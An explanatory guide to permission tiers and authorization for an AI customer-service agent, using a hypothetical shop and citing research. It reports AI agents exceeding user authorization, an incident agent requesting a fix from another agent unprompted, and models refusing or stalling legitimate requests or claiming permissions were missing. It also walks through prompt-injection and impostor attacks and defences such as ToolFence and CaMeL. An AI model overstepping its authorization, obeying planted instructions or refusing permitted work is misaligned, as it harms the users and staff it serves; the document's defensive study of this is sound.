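In Claude Tag, scheduled jobs use the channel's access and never anyone's personal connections. A member who creates a job therefore can't use it to reach anything the channel can't, according to Anthropic's *Restrict where Claude Tag operates*. But the setting that restricts who may use Claude covers only messages that people send themselves. Claude can still reply when a bot or an automated workflow mentions it in a post, according to Anthropic.

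Suppose the shop's website has a complaint form that posts each complaint in a staff channel and tags the agent to have it look up the order. A stranger wrote the complaint, but the agent handles it with the staff channel's permissions. Under Mattermost's rule, the agent would have only the tools cleared for unattended use. A shop using Claude Tag could get much the same protection by sending the complaints to a separate channel where the agent can only look up orders.

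## Designing the permission tiers

To set its permission tiers, the shop has to decide how much harm each action could do, how strong a proof of identity the action requires, and who may request it on which channel. Suppose the agent can read the help pages, look up an order, change a delivery address, pay a small refund (up to $50), pay a large refund (over $50) and export many orders at once. People reach it through the public web chat, email, the customers' app and the staff chat. All the amounts and probabilities in this example are invented.

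### Grading the actions

The shop can grade each action by how sensitive its data is, whether anyone can undo it, how much money one call can lose and how many people it affects.

| Action | Data involved | Can the shop undo it? | Largest loss from one call | People affected | Minimum strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read help pages | Public | Nothing to undo | None | None | 0 |
| Look up an order | Name, address, purchases | No | Hard to price | One | 1 |
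| Pay a small refund | One order | Rarely | $50 | One | 1 |
| Change a delivery address | One address | Until the parcel leaves | $300 | One | 2 |
| Pay a large refund | One order | Rarely | $1,000 | One | 3 |
| Export orders in bulk | Names, addresses, purchases | No | Hard to price | Up to 5,000 | 3, plus a second employee's approval |

The last column uses a simple scale:

- At strength 0, the requester has proved nothing.
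- At strength 1, the requester has shown control of the mailbox on file or typed the account's password. The shop treats these as equal because a customer can reset the password through the mailbox.
- At strength 2, the requester has used two different factors, roughly NIST's AAL2.
- At strength 3, the requester has logged in with a phishing-resistant security key.

The shop should grade each action by its riskiest feature. If it averaged the features instead, a bulk export might get a moderate grade because it moves no money, even though it could expose 5,000 people's data.

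Even read access needs a permission tier because, as OpenAI notes, a company can't always undo a disclosure. Microsoft recommends separate roles for reading and writing, with extra approval for deleting data, exporting it or changing privileges. Exporting warrants that extra approval even though it is only a form of reading.

The shop also has to consider what several calls can do together. OpenAI suggests looking at an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome it can produce before somebody else has to make a decision. If the agent can pay forty $50 refunds in one conversation, its maximum completed effect is $2,000, so grading the refund tool as a $50 risk is a mistake.

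An impostor can sometimes use one tool to gain access to others. Suppose a shop verifies customers by emailing them a code, then adds a tool for changing the email address on a customer's account. An impostor who can change the address will receive the next code and pass the check. The tool therefore needs stronger proof than control of the mailbox, even though changing an address looks like a minor clerical task.

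Sometimes the shop can redesign an action to need a lower grade of authentication. For example, a refund that can only go back to the card used for the purchase is of little use to an impostor. Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, gives a similar example in his guide *Zero risk isn't the job*. If an agent uses web search results while handling someone's email, he would let it draft messages but not send them outside the company without human review.

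### The mapping rule

Once the shop has graded its actions, it can work out what the agent may do for any request:

permitted actions = what the requester's role allows ∩ what the agent may ever do ∩ what the channel allows ∩ actions whose required strength has been met

The symbol ∩ stands for the items that lists have in common, so an action is permitted only if it is on all four lists. An action includes its inputs, such as the amount and order number in a $40 refund on order 4417.

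**What the requester's role allows** depends on the account they have authenticated to. An anonymous user can read the help pages. A customer can also look up their own orders, change the delivery address and get small refunds. Ben, in customer service, can do the same for any order. Dana, in accounts, can also pay large refunds, up to $5,000, and export orders.

**The agent's maximum permissions** are the same for everyone. The shop caps the agent's refunds at $1,000 and its exports at 5,000 orders, and gives it no tool for deleting records. Dana can still pay a larger refund herself in the order system.

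The shop should base this list on what the tools can reach, not on how models usually use them. Clinton describes an agent that Anthropic built to help with security incidents, which could read logs, write in Slack and draft a report. In November 2025, Anthropic moved it to a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause and, before any human had arrived, used Slack to ask another agent to write a fix. The limits worked, because a person reviewed the fix before it went live, but nobody had planned for the agent to request one.

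A channel's permissions are an upper limit on what anyone can do there. In the three public channels, the shop limits order tools to the requester's own orders.

**The required strength** comes from the grading table. It has to be separate from the role because authentication and authorization can fail independently.

Each list can only remove actions, which limits the damage from some mistakes. If an administrator accidentally adds large refunds to the web chat's list, an anonymous visitor still can't get one. But the lists protect less well against a stolen identity. A thief who gets into Dana's account at strength 3 passes both the role check and the strength check.

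An agent with a channel-based identity does not use the first list, the requester's role. Clinton describes Claude Tag as a service account with "no human identity attached". If the shop used such an agent in its staff chat, Ben could request the same large refunds as Dana.

Clinton prefers an agent with its own narrow account because he thinks accountability becomes ambiguous when an agent uses a person's delegated identity in systems that the person isn't watching. The mapping rule can create this situation, for example when the shop's agent chases invoices for Dana overnight. His concern is valid, but the shop can address most of it by recording both the requester and the agent for every call.

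### The shop's table and four requests

Applying the rule to every channel gives the following table. Where an entry is "No", the agent can direct the requester to another channel or pass the request to an employee.

| Action | Web chat | Email | Customers' app | Staff chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read help pages | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone | Ben and Dana |
| Look up an order | Customer, after an emailed code | Customer, with the reply sent to the address on file | Customer | Ben and Dana |
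| Pay a small refund | Customer, after an emailed code | No | Customer | Ben and Dana |
| Change a delivery address | No | No | Customer, with two factors | Ben and Dana |
| Pay a large refund | No | No | No | Dana |
| Export orders in bulk | No | No | No | Dana, with a second employee's approval |

Emails often contain text forwarded from other people, so the shop doesn't pay refunds requested by email. Everyone in the staff chat logs in with a security key, and the shop has linked their chat accounts to the order system with equally strong checks. Without equally strong checks, the weakest-link rule would give their requests a lower authentication strength.

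The agent refuses each of these four requests because of a different list:

| Request | Role | Agent | Channel | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer in the app, logged in with only a password, wants to change her delivery address | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| Ben, in the staff chat, wants to pay a $400 refund | **No** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dana, in the staff chat, wants to pay a $1,500 refund | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes |
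| Dana, in the public web chat and logged in with her security key, wants to pay a $400 refund on order 4417 | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes |

The next step for each person depends on which list caused the refusal. The customer can add a second factor and try again. More proof wouldn't help Ben, so the agent should offer to pass his request to Dana. Dana can pay the $1,500 refund by hand, and for the $400 refund she only has to switch to the staff chat.

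If Dana hadn't logged in to the public chat, her request would have failed on role and strength as well as channel.

### Where to set the threshold

Stronger checks cost money and annoy honest customers, some of whom give up. The shop can estimate whether a further check is worthwhile by comparing the loss it would prevent with its cost:

p × s × L > c

Here p is the chance that someone who has passed the checks so far is an impostor, s is the share of those impostors that the new check would stop, L is the loss if an impostor succeeds, and c is the cost of the check per request. Suppose one in 500 requesters at strength 1 is an impostor (p = 0.002). A second factor would stop 90% of them (s = 0.9) and cost $0.40 per request (c = $0.40), including business lost when customers give up.

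| Action | Loss (L) | Expected saving (p × s × L) | Cost (c) | Ask for a second factor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a small refund | $50 | $0.09 | $0.40 | No |
| Change a delivery address | $300 | $0.54 | $0.40 | Yes |

The break-even loss is 0.40 ÷ (0.002 × 0.9), or about $222.

The same calculation helps explain why the shop reserves large refunds for staff. After the second factor, only one requester in 5,000 is an impostor. If a security key stops 90% of those, it saves an average of $0.18 on a $1,000 refund. That is worthwhile for Dana, who already has a key and can use it in a few seconds, at a cost of perhaps $0.05, but it wouldn't justify sending a $25 key to a customer who wants one refund.

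The weakness of this method is that the shop can only guess p. If impostors are ten times as common as it thinks, the break-even loss falls to about $22, and even small refunds need a second factor. p also varies by action, because impostors ask for things they can profit from, so the shop will learn little about p for refunds by measuring it for questions about opening hours.

The shop can also easily underestimate the loss. It should include what the customer loses, or it will choose weak checks whenever somebody else bears the loss. Some losses can't sensibly be given a monetary value. For example, a leaked address could endanger someone hiding from a violent former partner. The shop should therefore use judgement to set a minimum strength of authentication for personal data, and use the calculation mainly where money is at stake.

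*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) proposes a method for deciding what an agent may do. Organisations assess the likelihood and consequences of each risk, but the risk score doesn't automatically determine how much independence the agent gets.

### Why repeated attempts break the threshold

The calculation treats each request separately, but an attacker can automate thousands of them. If an impostor has a 1% chance of getting past a check, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

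An attacker can also keep every request below the threshold. Suppose the shop normally gets 3,000 requests a month for small refunds. It estimates that six come from impostors, who take $300 in total. Requiring a second factor for everyone would cost $1,200, so the shop sensibly doesn't do it.

Then someone buys the passwords to 1,000 customers' mailboxes and uses a program to request a $50 refund from each account. Each refund is small enough to pass, so the shop loses $50,000, far more than it had meant to risk. A second factor would have stopped about $45,000 of this and cost $1,600 for all 4,000 requests.

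The shop therefore needs limits on totals as well as single requests:

- A limit per order prevents a customer from splitting a $1,000 refund into twenty small ones.
- A limit per customer restricts what a thief can take from one account.
- A limit per receiving card catches many accounts sending money to the same place.
- A daily limit for the whole agent covers attacks spread across many accounts and cards.

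In the example, only the last two limits would offer much protection against the 1,000 stolen mailboxes, and the attacker could avoid the limit per card by using many cards. If the shop normally pays about 100 small refunds a day, it could set the daily limit at 150, which would cap its daily loss at $7,500.

A daily limit also lets an attacker block everyone else's refunds by using it up. When the agent reaches the limit, the shop could require a second factor for the rest of the day, so honest customers can still get their money.

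Cuneo and colleagues include such totals in what they call an agent's operating envelope, which sets out its permitted actions and their limits. Anyone deciding whether to deploy an agent has to consider simultaneous actions, the order of actions and their combined exposure. In one of their examples, an agent making investments mustn't use up money that the client needs for a bill they have already approved. The investment and the bill payment could each pass their own checks but together exceed the client's available money.

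### How published schemes divide the levels

NIST's three authentication levels describe how strong a person's login is. Cuneo and colleagues propose five levels for how independently an agent may act. The last column applies them to the shop.

| Level | What the agent may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Assist | Find, summarise and present information | Look up an order |
| 1, Recommend | Analyse a case and recommend what to do, while a person decides and acts | Suggest that Dana reject a suspicious refund |
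| 2, Act with approval | Carry out a consequential action after a person approves it | Export orders |
| 3, Bounded autonomous | Carry out a defined class of actions without separate approvals | Pay small refunds |
| 4, High-authority autonomous | Coordinate broader tasks under supervision | None |

The shop needs both kinds of level. Putting small refunds at level 3 lets the agent pay them without asking an employee each time, but it doesn't determine which requesters can get one. A strong login also doesn't determine whether an export needs a second person's approval.

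Cuneo and colleagues illustrate their method with a fictional bank. Its assistant can look up a client's accounts freely but needs the client's approval for each payment. The assistant serves only clients who have already authenticated, so the bank doesn't face the shop's problem of strangers and staff using the same agent. Cuneo and colleagues acknowledge that the method is untested, so there is no evidence yet that five levels lead to better decisions than three.

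### Access to models by vetted identity

AI developers now use permission tiers for the models themselves. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The difference in what users can do therefore comes from who they are and what Anthropic has approved.

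For security work, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Investigating attacks, analysing malware | Authorised attacks on an organisation's systems to test them | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
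| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Login required | Multi-factor; phishing-resistant from 15 December 2026 | Phishing-resistant | Phishing-resistant, with single sign-on |
| Other requirements | API keys replaced at least weekly | The same, plus background checks, company devices and network controls | The same, plus malware protection on managed devices |

The program has a counterpart to every list in the mapping rule. A user's role determines whether they belong to the approved team. Some activities, such as extortion, are prohibited in every tier. Administrators limit access to specific workspaces or roles, and each tier has its own login requirements. But organisations attest to many of these controls themselves, so the program depends partly on their honesty.

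OpenAI's trusted access programme, Daybreak, has two tiers above the standard safeguards. Daybreak Blue is for most defensive security work, and Daybreak Red is for advanced testing and research. As OpenAI described it at the end of November 2026, what a tier unlocks depends on the model:

| Models | Standard | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
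| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

The same approval permits less on newer models, probably because they can do more damage. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes Astra as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, which requires stronger safeguards. The shop should review its grades when it changes the agent's model, even if the tools stay the same.

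The gap between tiers can be very large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with the Blue tier, while GPT-5.6 Cyber, available through the Red tier, completed 95.0%. Blue removed the filters around the model, but the model itself still refused nearly all of these requests. Blue is meant for less dangerous work, so the test doesn't measure how useful Blue is to most of its users.

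Both companies restrict individuals to the lowest vetted tier. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September 2026, but a key doesn't qualify anyone for Red. As with Ben's refused refund, stronger authentication doesn't make up for lacking the right role. The restriction gives the companies an organisation to hold responsible, but it excludes skilled independent researchers from higher tiers.

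The shop couldn't use either programme to give its public agent these reduced safeguards. Daybreak is for internal use only, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

### How many tiers to have

The shop has four channels, four roles and four strengths, which makes 64 combinations. Most of these can't occur or lead to the same permissions, so it needs only six tiers:

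1. anonymous users, who get the help pages
2. customers writing by email, who can also look up their orders
3. customers who have entered an emailed code in the web chat or a password in the app, who can also get small refunds
4. customers who have used two factors in the app, who can also change delivery addresses
5. customer service staff in the staff chat
6. accounts staff in the staff chat

Microsoft recommends building roles around small tasks, such as creating a draft ticket, which could produce dozens of roles. One tier can contain several of these roles, so the shop doesn't need dozens of tiers. It should add a tier only when some requesters need to take an action that others in their current tier shouldn't be able to take.

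Having too few tiers gives people access they don't need. On Anthropic's Team plan, for example, approval for Defense Access applies to every user. If there are too many tiers, nobody can test them all or remember what they permit, so administrators may put people in a higher tier to be safe. Microsoft has seen teams do this with broad roles. An agent starts with permission to read, somebody wants it to fix what it finds, and the team grants it more access than they intended.

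### When a signal is missing

Some of the information a tier depends on may be missing. The identity provider might leave out how Dana logged in, or the staff chat might not identify the room. The agent's software should then use the lowest value consistent with the information it has. If the request came from Dana's account but the login method is missing, the software should treat her authentication strength as 0.

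According to OpenAI, approval for Daybreak doesn't reduce refusals on its own, because someone also has to switch Daybreak on for the request. If a program using GPT-6.1 Terra leaves out the setting, it gets the standard safeguards. Anthropic is stricter about its limits on users. If an organisation on its developer platform exceeds its tier's limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it complies.

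If the identity provider fails for an afternoon, Dana and Ben fall back to the lowest tier, where the agent treats them as anonymous users and is no longer useful to them. The shop needs another way for them to work, such as using the order system directly. The shop shouldn't have a setting that skips the checks during an outage, since an attacker could then cause an outage to get past them.

The software should also record "unknown" separately from "failed", because a missing login method usually indicates a technical fault, while a failed login may be an attack.

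### People who can't pass a strong check

Some honest customers have no smartphone, share a device with relatives, or have a disability that makes a particular check impossible. Identity proofing excludes others. For example, Anthropic requires individuals applying to its security program to have a physical government-issued photo ID and may ask them for a live selfie. Some people might also object to giving a company these images, which an outside firm, Persona, collects and holds for Anthropic.

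The shop mustn't drop the check for anyone who asks, because an impostor will ask too. It could instead offer a different check of similar strength. A customer without a phone might use a small device that generates codes, or bring identification to a branch.

If a customer can't use a second factor, the company could also change the action, for example by refunding the card used for the purchase or holding a parcel at a branch until she collects it with identification. For everything else, she should be able to reach an employee who can look into her case. That employee's permissions need limits too, since an impostor who can't get past the agent may try to persuade the employee instead.

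## Enforcing the tiers in software or in the model

The shop could apply its six tiers by putting the user's tier in the model's instructions: "The user is Ben from customer service. He may pay refunds of up to $50." Or it could have ordinary software work out Ben's tier and refuse to run any call outside it. The instructions make the model less likely to request a $400 refund for Ben, but only the software can block the request if the model makes it.

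Surapani and colleagues argue that a prompt can't be an enforcement point because a model follows its instructions only with some probability, nobody can verify that it will follow them under every attack, and the model leaves no reliable record of its decisions. Microsoft likewise warns against relying on prompts instead of hard limits. But instructions are easy to write and can express things that rules can't, so it matters how well models follow them.

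### The order of the checks

Suppose Ben writes in the staff chat, "Please refund $400 on order 4417, and tell me whether this customer has complained before."

The software should establish who sent a message before the model sees it. When Ben writes in the staff chat, the software gets his permanent account ID and the strength of his login from the chat, looks up his tier, and stores the tier where the model can't change it. If Ben writes, "I'm covering for Dana today, so use her limits," his tier stays the same.

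Agent software often loses this information. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw and three related programs. All four used the sender's identity mainly to decide whether a message could reach the agent, although OpenClaw also reserves some tools for its owner. The researchers found no check that compared a tool call with the user's permissions. One program gave the model the sender's first name, which anyone can copy.

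Next, the software gives the model only the tools in Ben's tier. The model might still call a tool it wasn't offered, perhaps because an attacker mentioned its name, so the software also has to refuse calls to any tool outside the tier. Limiting the tools isn't enough by itself, because the refund tool Ben needs for $50 refunds can also pay $400.

The software should also hold the credentials. The model writes only an order number and an amount, and the software adds the order system's key when it sends the call. If the key were in the model's instructions, it could end up in a reply. Zhou and Zhang describe a stricter design called SUDP. The user approves a standard description of one operation, and a separate custodian holds the credentials and runs only the operation that matches. Someone may still be able to misuse a key without seeing it, as with the exposed Flowise installation.

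When the model requests a call, the software compares the inputs with the tier's rules. For a customer using the app, the rules for refunds might be:

- The order belongs to the customer who logged in.
- The amount is at most $50.
- The money goes back to the card used for the purchase.
- The refund keeps the order, the customer, the card and the agent within their total limits.

The customer's ID has to come from the stored login. If the model fills it in, an impostor can try to get the model to enter another customer's ID. Ben's request fails because of the amount.

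For some inputs, the software also has to check where the value came from. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to pay the recipient named on a particular bill, while an attacker's message tells the agent to send the money to a different account. Checking only the tool and the amount would let the payment through, because both are correct. Their system, ToolFence, requires the recipient to come from the bill the user specified.

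According to Surapani and colleagues, a check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass, while a check in the order system is harder to bypass but may identify only the agent's account. The shop should use both. It can apply Ben's $50 limit in the agent's software and also pass his identity to the order system, which checks the limit again. Microsoft recommends that every connected service repeat the check on each call, because otherwise a service that relies on an earlier check becomes the least secure part of the system.

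When Ben asks about complaints, the look-up tool should filter the records before it returns them. It can retrieve only this customer's complaints and leave out any fields Ben isn't allowed to read, so the rest never reaches the model. If the tool returned every complaint and the model had instructions about which ones to mention, only the model's judgement would keep the others private.

Finally, the software logs each call, including those it refuses. The log should record the requester, the agent, the identity it runs under, the tier, the inputs and the result. Microsoft also recommends an ID that links the original request to every call it led to. Microsoft describes a log of only the model's replies as "useless for forensics".

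### How well models apply role rules

Researchers have tested whether models can enforce permissions themselves. Databases are convenient for this because software can determine exactly which tables and columns a query uses. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) gave models a question, a database's structure and a user's permissions. The models had to write a query if the user was entitled to the answer and refuse otherwise.

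Klisura and colleagues scored the refusals from 0 to 1, penalising both missed and unnecessary ones. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.80 on one set of databases and 0.70 on another when a single prompt covered everything. Having a second model call check the finished query raised the scores to 0.88 and 0.85. Longer policies made every design less reliable. The researchers tested small, older models, but they cite earlier work in which even GPT-4.1 struggled when several access rules interacted.

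*Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei et al., 2026) describes a larger test, with 21,502 combinations of question and role. Putting the policy in the prompt did not reliably prevent unauthorised queries. Sometimes a model reasoned correctly about the rule and then wrote a query that broke it, so a sensible explanation is poor evidence that the model's next call is allowed.

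Siu and colleagues tested agents that could also send emails and change files. They wrote 135 pairs of scenarios in which the request stayed the same but one fact about permission changed, such as whether the user had access to a client's files. The model passed a pair only if it carried out the authorised request and refused the unauthorised one, so a model that always refused would score zero. These are the averages for ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, that they ran in April and May 2026:

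| What the model received | Unauthorised requests refused | Authorised requests completed | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about permissions | 40% | 61% | 6% |
| A label saying who wrote each text and whether the software had verified them | 54% | 63% | 20% |
| A list of what the request may do | 83% | 61% | 46% |
| Both | 86% | 63% | 49% |
| Both, with software blocking every unauthorised call | 100% | 63% | 63% |

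Even with both kinds of information, the models carried out about one in seven unauthorised requests. If the shop relied on instructions and its agent failed at the same rate, Ben could get his $400 refund by asking several times.

Siu and colleagues calculated the last row by taking the results from the row above and counting every unauthorised call as blocked. For two thirds of the pairs, real software could block those calls by looking up a list of permissions. For the rest, the right answer depended on who had written a document, so the software would have to trace which text had led to the call.

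The models failed to complete 37% of authorised requests, and blocking calls did not help with these failures because software can run only the calls a model makes. Siu and colleagues examined 500 of the failures and found that in 22% the model had refused because the material was sensitive, without mentioning permissions. In another 12%, it claimed that the user lacked a permission, although nothing it had received indicated this.

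Newer models still have both problems. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) also used paired versions of each task, but the model had to find the deciding fact in a company's records, such as whether someone had verified a new payee. Some records were off limits until the model had confirmed a condition was met. GPT 6.2 Astra handled both versions of a task correctly 59.8% of the time, Gemini 4 Neon 59.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 27.3%. Zhao and Lin used trial runs to select the 100 tasks and make them harder, so these scores don't show how often the models would fail at ordinary work.

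The kinds of failure are more informative than the scores. Reading a protected record too early accounted for 78.3% of violations, and only 9.3% were wrong decisions by a model that had already gathered enough evidence. In the unauthorised versions, Gemini 4 Neon never took a forbidden action such as making a payment, but it read protected records too early in about a third of them. GPT 6.2 Astra rarely read records too early, but it refused or put off 31.8% of legitimate requests.

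If a model reads a customer's file and then refuses to discuss it, a later message might still get the model to reveal the contents. Filtering records before retrieval prevents this regardless of the model, provided the software can check the condition for accessing them.

An agent needs limits even when no one is attacking it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports that agents exceeded what the user had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. They did so more often under harmless pressures in the task (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%).

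### Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers can also train a model to give some sources priority, so that the shop's instructions outrank a customer's message and both outrank the text of a web page. StruQ and SecAlign are methods with a related aim. StruQ trains a model to separate instructions from data by their format, and SecAlign trains it to prefer answers that follow the legitimate instruction over those that follow a planted one.

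Li and colleagues tested StruQ and SecAlign on Llama 3.3 70B. On AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, StruQ reduced the attack success rate from 15.5% to 3.4% and SecAlign reduced it to 1.5%. When there was no attack, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 59.8% to 50.2% with StruQ and 48.1% with SecAlign. The training was much less effective against AgentLAB, whose attacks unfold over many steps. The success rate fell from 82.1% to 52.3% with StruQ and 45.6% with SecAlign.

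Training doesn't always make a model less useful. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), additional training of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B cut the rate of successful attacks on AgentDojo's easiest tasks from 4.2% to 0.9%, and the model completed more of its tasks while under attack. A second round of training cut successful attacks to zero but reversed part of the gain in completed tasks.

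Such training leaves the software fewer bad requests to stop, but it solves only part of the shop's problem. A well-trained model might correctly rank Dana's message above a supplier's email she pasted in, but that ranking doesn't determine whether Dana may pay a $1,500 refund.

### Tested systems for checking tool calls

ToolFence is one of several research systems that put a check between the model and its tools. It works like this:

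1. A separate model reads the user's request and a reviewed list of tools, but no outside text. It writes rules for the task that specify which tools the agent may call, where sensitive inputs must come from and how many times it may make each call.
2. Ordinary software compares every call with these rules.
3. If the task turns out to need a call that the rules don't cover, another isolated model reviews the proposal and can approve it. The software then checks the call again before running it.

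With the model Qwen3-max on AgentDojo, ToolFence reduced successful attacks from 21.2% to 0%. The share of tasks completed without an attack fell from 66.3% to 64.3%, so the protection cost two tasks in every hundred. Li and colleagues compared it with several other defences:

| Defence | How it works | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack | AgentLAB attacks that succeeded |
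|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 21.2% | 66.3% | 76.3% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text in the prompt | 11.2% | 70.1% | 74.4% |
| PromptArmor | Removes suspicious text before the model reads it | 0.8% | 63.2% | 60.3% |
| CaMeL | Plans from the user's request alone and tracks where data came from | 0% | 43.1% | 35.2% |
| ToolFence | Checks each call and its inputs | 0% | 64.3% | 29.4% |

In the last column, even the best system let through more than a quarter of the AgentLAB attacks, so it is risky to rely on AgentDojo alone. ToolFence also slowed the agent. In a timed subset, tasks took 1.63 times as long with ToolFence as without it, compared with 12.95 times for CaMeL.

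Progent, an earlier system that also checks tool names and inputs, has had more testing by other groups. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) report in *Progent* that the system reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports that 3.8% of attacks got past Progent and that the agent completed 59 of 97 tasks when no attack was present. In the same comparison, CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 29 tasks. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), no attacks got past Progent with policies written by hand. The results probably differ because the tests used different models and policies, so a shop would have to test a system on its own agent.

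These benchmarks test planted instructions, but not the shop's other problem, in which an anonymous visitor openly asks for something only staff may have. Software can handle such requests more easily, because comparing $400 with a $50 limit requires no understanding of the task. The check can still fail if the limit is wrong, the identity is false or a call can reach the order system by another route.

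The surveys also identify gaps in the evidence. Surapani and colleagues found no agreed way to evaluate such systems, and they want tests to measure wrongly refused requests, delays and the burden on users as well as attacks. Zhou and Zhang want tests to cover what the agent could still do, not just what it did. For example, an agent that never misused its export tool in a thousand runs may still be able to export everything.

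Surapani and colleagues report that the main cloud services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft can limit an agent's roles and categories of tools, but can't tie a particular call to the user's task. Hardy's capabilities would leave the agent no extra authority to misuse, but no framework in the survey enforces them from the user through to the tool.

### What fixed rules can't judge

Software that enforces the tiers can't judge meaning. A rule can keep the agent from reading the salary column, for example, but it can't detect whether a summary reveals somebody's salary.

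In an example from Fei and colleagues, Ben plans shifts, so he may see hourly wages and hours worked but not salaries. He asks the agent what a colleague earned last year. The agent reads only the columns Ben is allowed to see, but it multiplies $20 by 1,800 hours and answers $36,000.

Filtering before retrieval still answers much of the objection. If the model receives only records that Ben may read, its summary can reveal only what he could have worked out from them himself. Here the fault is in the shop's rules, which let Ben read two columns from which he can work out the one they withhold. The shop could instead give him the hours and only the total wage bill for each shift.

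But an agent makes such deductions much easier, particularly when it can combine a calendar, a mailbox and a customer database that nobody would have searched together by hand. Surapani and colleagues consider this one of the main unsolved problems in authorization for agents.

The objection is stronger when the agent needs information that the requester isn't allowed to see. If Ben asks whether an extra shift fits the wage budget, the answer depends on salaries. The shop can build a tool that does the calculation and returns only yes or no, so the salaries never reach the model. Ben could still estimate a salary by asking about many slightly different shifts, so the tool needs a limit on repeated questions.

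The agent has to write some answers in ordinary prose, such as a summary of a staff meeting where somebody mentioned salaries. The shop could have a second model check such a summary for salaries before the agent sends it. A separate check improved results in Klisura and colleagues' experiment, but it examined database queries, which are easier to judge than prose. The second model will sometimes be wrong, so it should be able to hold back a reply but never to release a record that the tier excludes.

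### What the model can add within the limits

The shop should still tell the model which tier applies. In the SudoBench calculation, once software blocked the unauthorised calls, information about permissions made little difference on average, but it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion of authorised requests from 32% to 60%. This information also helps when a request is refused. Fei and colleagues point out that a database that rejects a query leaves the user without an answer, even if a permitted query would have been useful. If the model has been told Ben's limits, it can offer to pass the $400 refund to Dana and answer his question about complaints in the meantime.

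Telling the model what to check can help even more. On 12 tasks with protected records, Zhao and Lin added a short checklist that named the policy and the conditions to confirm, without giving the answers. The checklist raised the share of tasks that four models handled correctly from between 30.6% and 86.1% to at least 97.2%. The shop could write such checklists for common jobs like changing a supplier's bank details, but not for requests it hasn't foreseen.

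A model can also apply least privilege to a single task, for example by giving up the refund tool when Dana asks only for a summary of complaints. In Progent, a model proposes changes to the rules as the work proceeds, and ordinary software checks whether each change would allow anything new. Changes that allow nothing new take effect immediately, and the rest need approval. Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of changes on AgentDojo needed it. The shop should also prevent any approval within a task from exceeding the limits set by the mapping rule.

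Finally, the model can recognise that a request is unclear and ask the user what they meant. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authorization in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The agents chose when to ask, so the questions may not have caused the whole difference. But if Dana writes "refund the Hendersons" and two customers have that name, both refunds may be within her limits, and the model can only find out which one she meant by asking her.

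## Raising and lowering access during a conversation

With step-up authentication, a shop asks for stronger proof of identity only when a request needs it. For example, a customer who logs in to the shop's app with her password can ask the agent where her parcel is, but the shop's rules require a second factor if she asks it to send the parcel to a different address. The shop could require both factors from the start, but most people who ask about a parcel never need the second one.

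### Asking for a stronger login

Bertocci and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, define a standard way to do this, also known as RFC 9470. For the new address, it works like this:

1. The agent's software asks the order system to change the address and presents the customer's access token.
2. The order system sees that the token came from a password-only login. It refuses with the error `insufficient_user_authentication` and, in a field called `acr_values`, names the kind of login it would accept.
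3. The agent's software sends the customer to the login page with that requirement.
4. She logs in there with both factors, and the login server issues a new token that records how and when she did so.
5. The agent's software repeats its request with the new token.
6. The order system checks the token and changes the address.

The order system can also require a recent login by specifying a maximum age in seconds (`max_age`). Suppose the shop sets the limit at 600 seconds, and Dana, who logged in at 9:02, asks for a $400 refund at 11:00. Her login is 7,080 seconds old, so she has to log in again. The agent's software can't avoid this by renewing her token, because a renewed token keeps the original login time.

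A customer with no second factor can't meet the requirement for a new address. Bertocci and Campbell want the login server to report a failure in such cases. If it issued another token as weak as the last one, the agent's software might keep sending her back to the login page.

The order system can require a stronger login based on the details of each request, such as the amount of a refund. The standard doesn't specify which requests need one.

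### Asking for wider permissions

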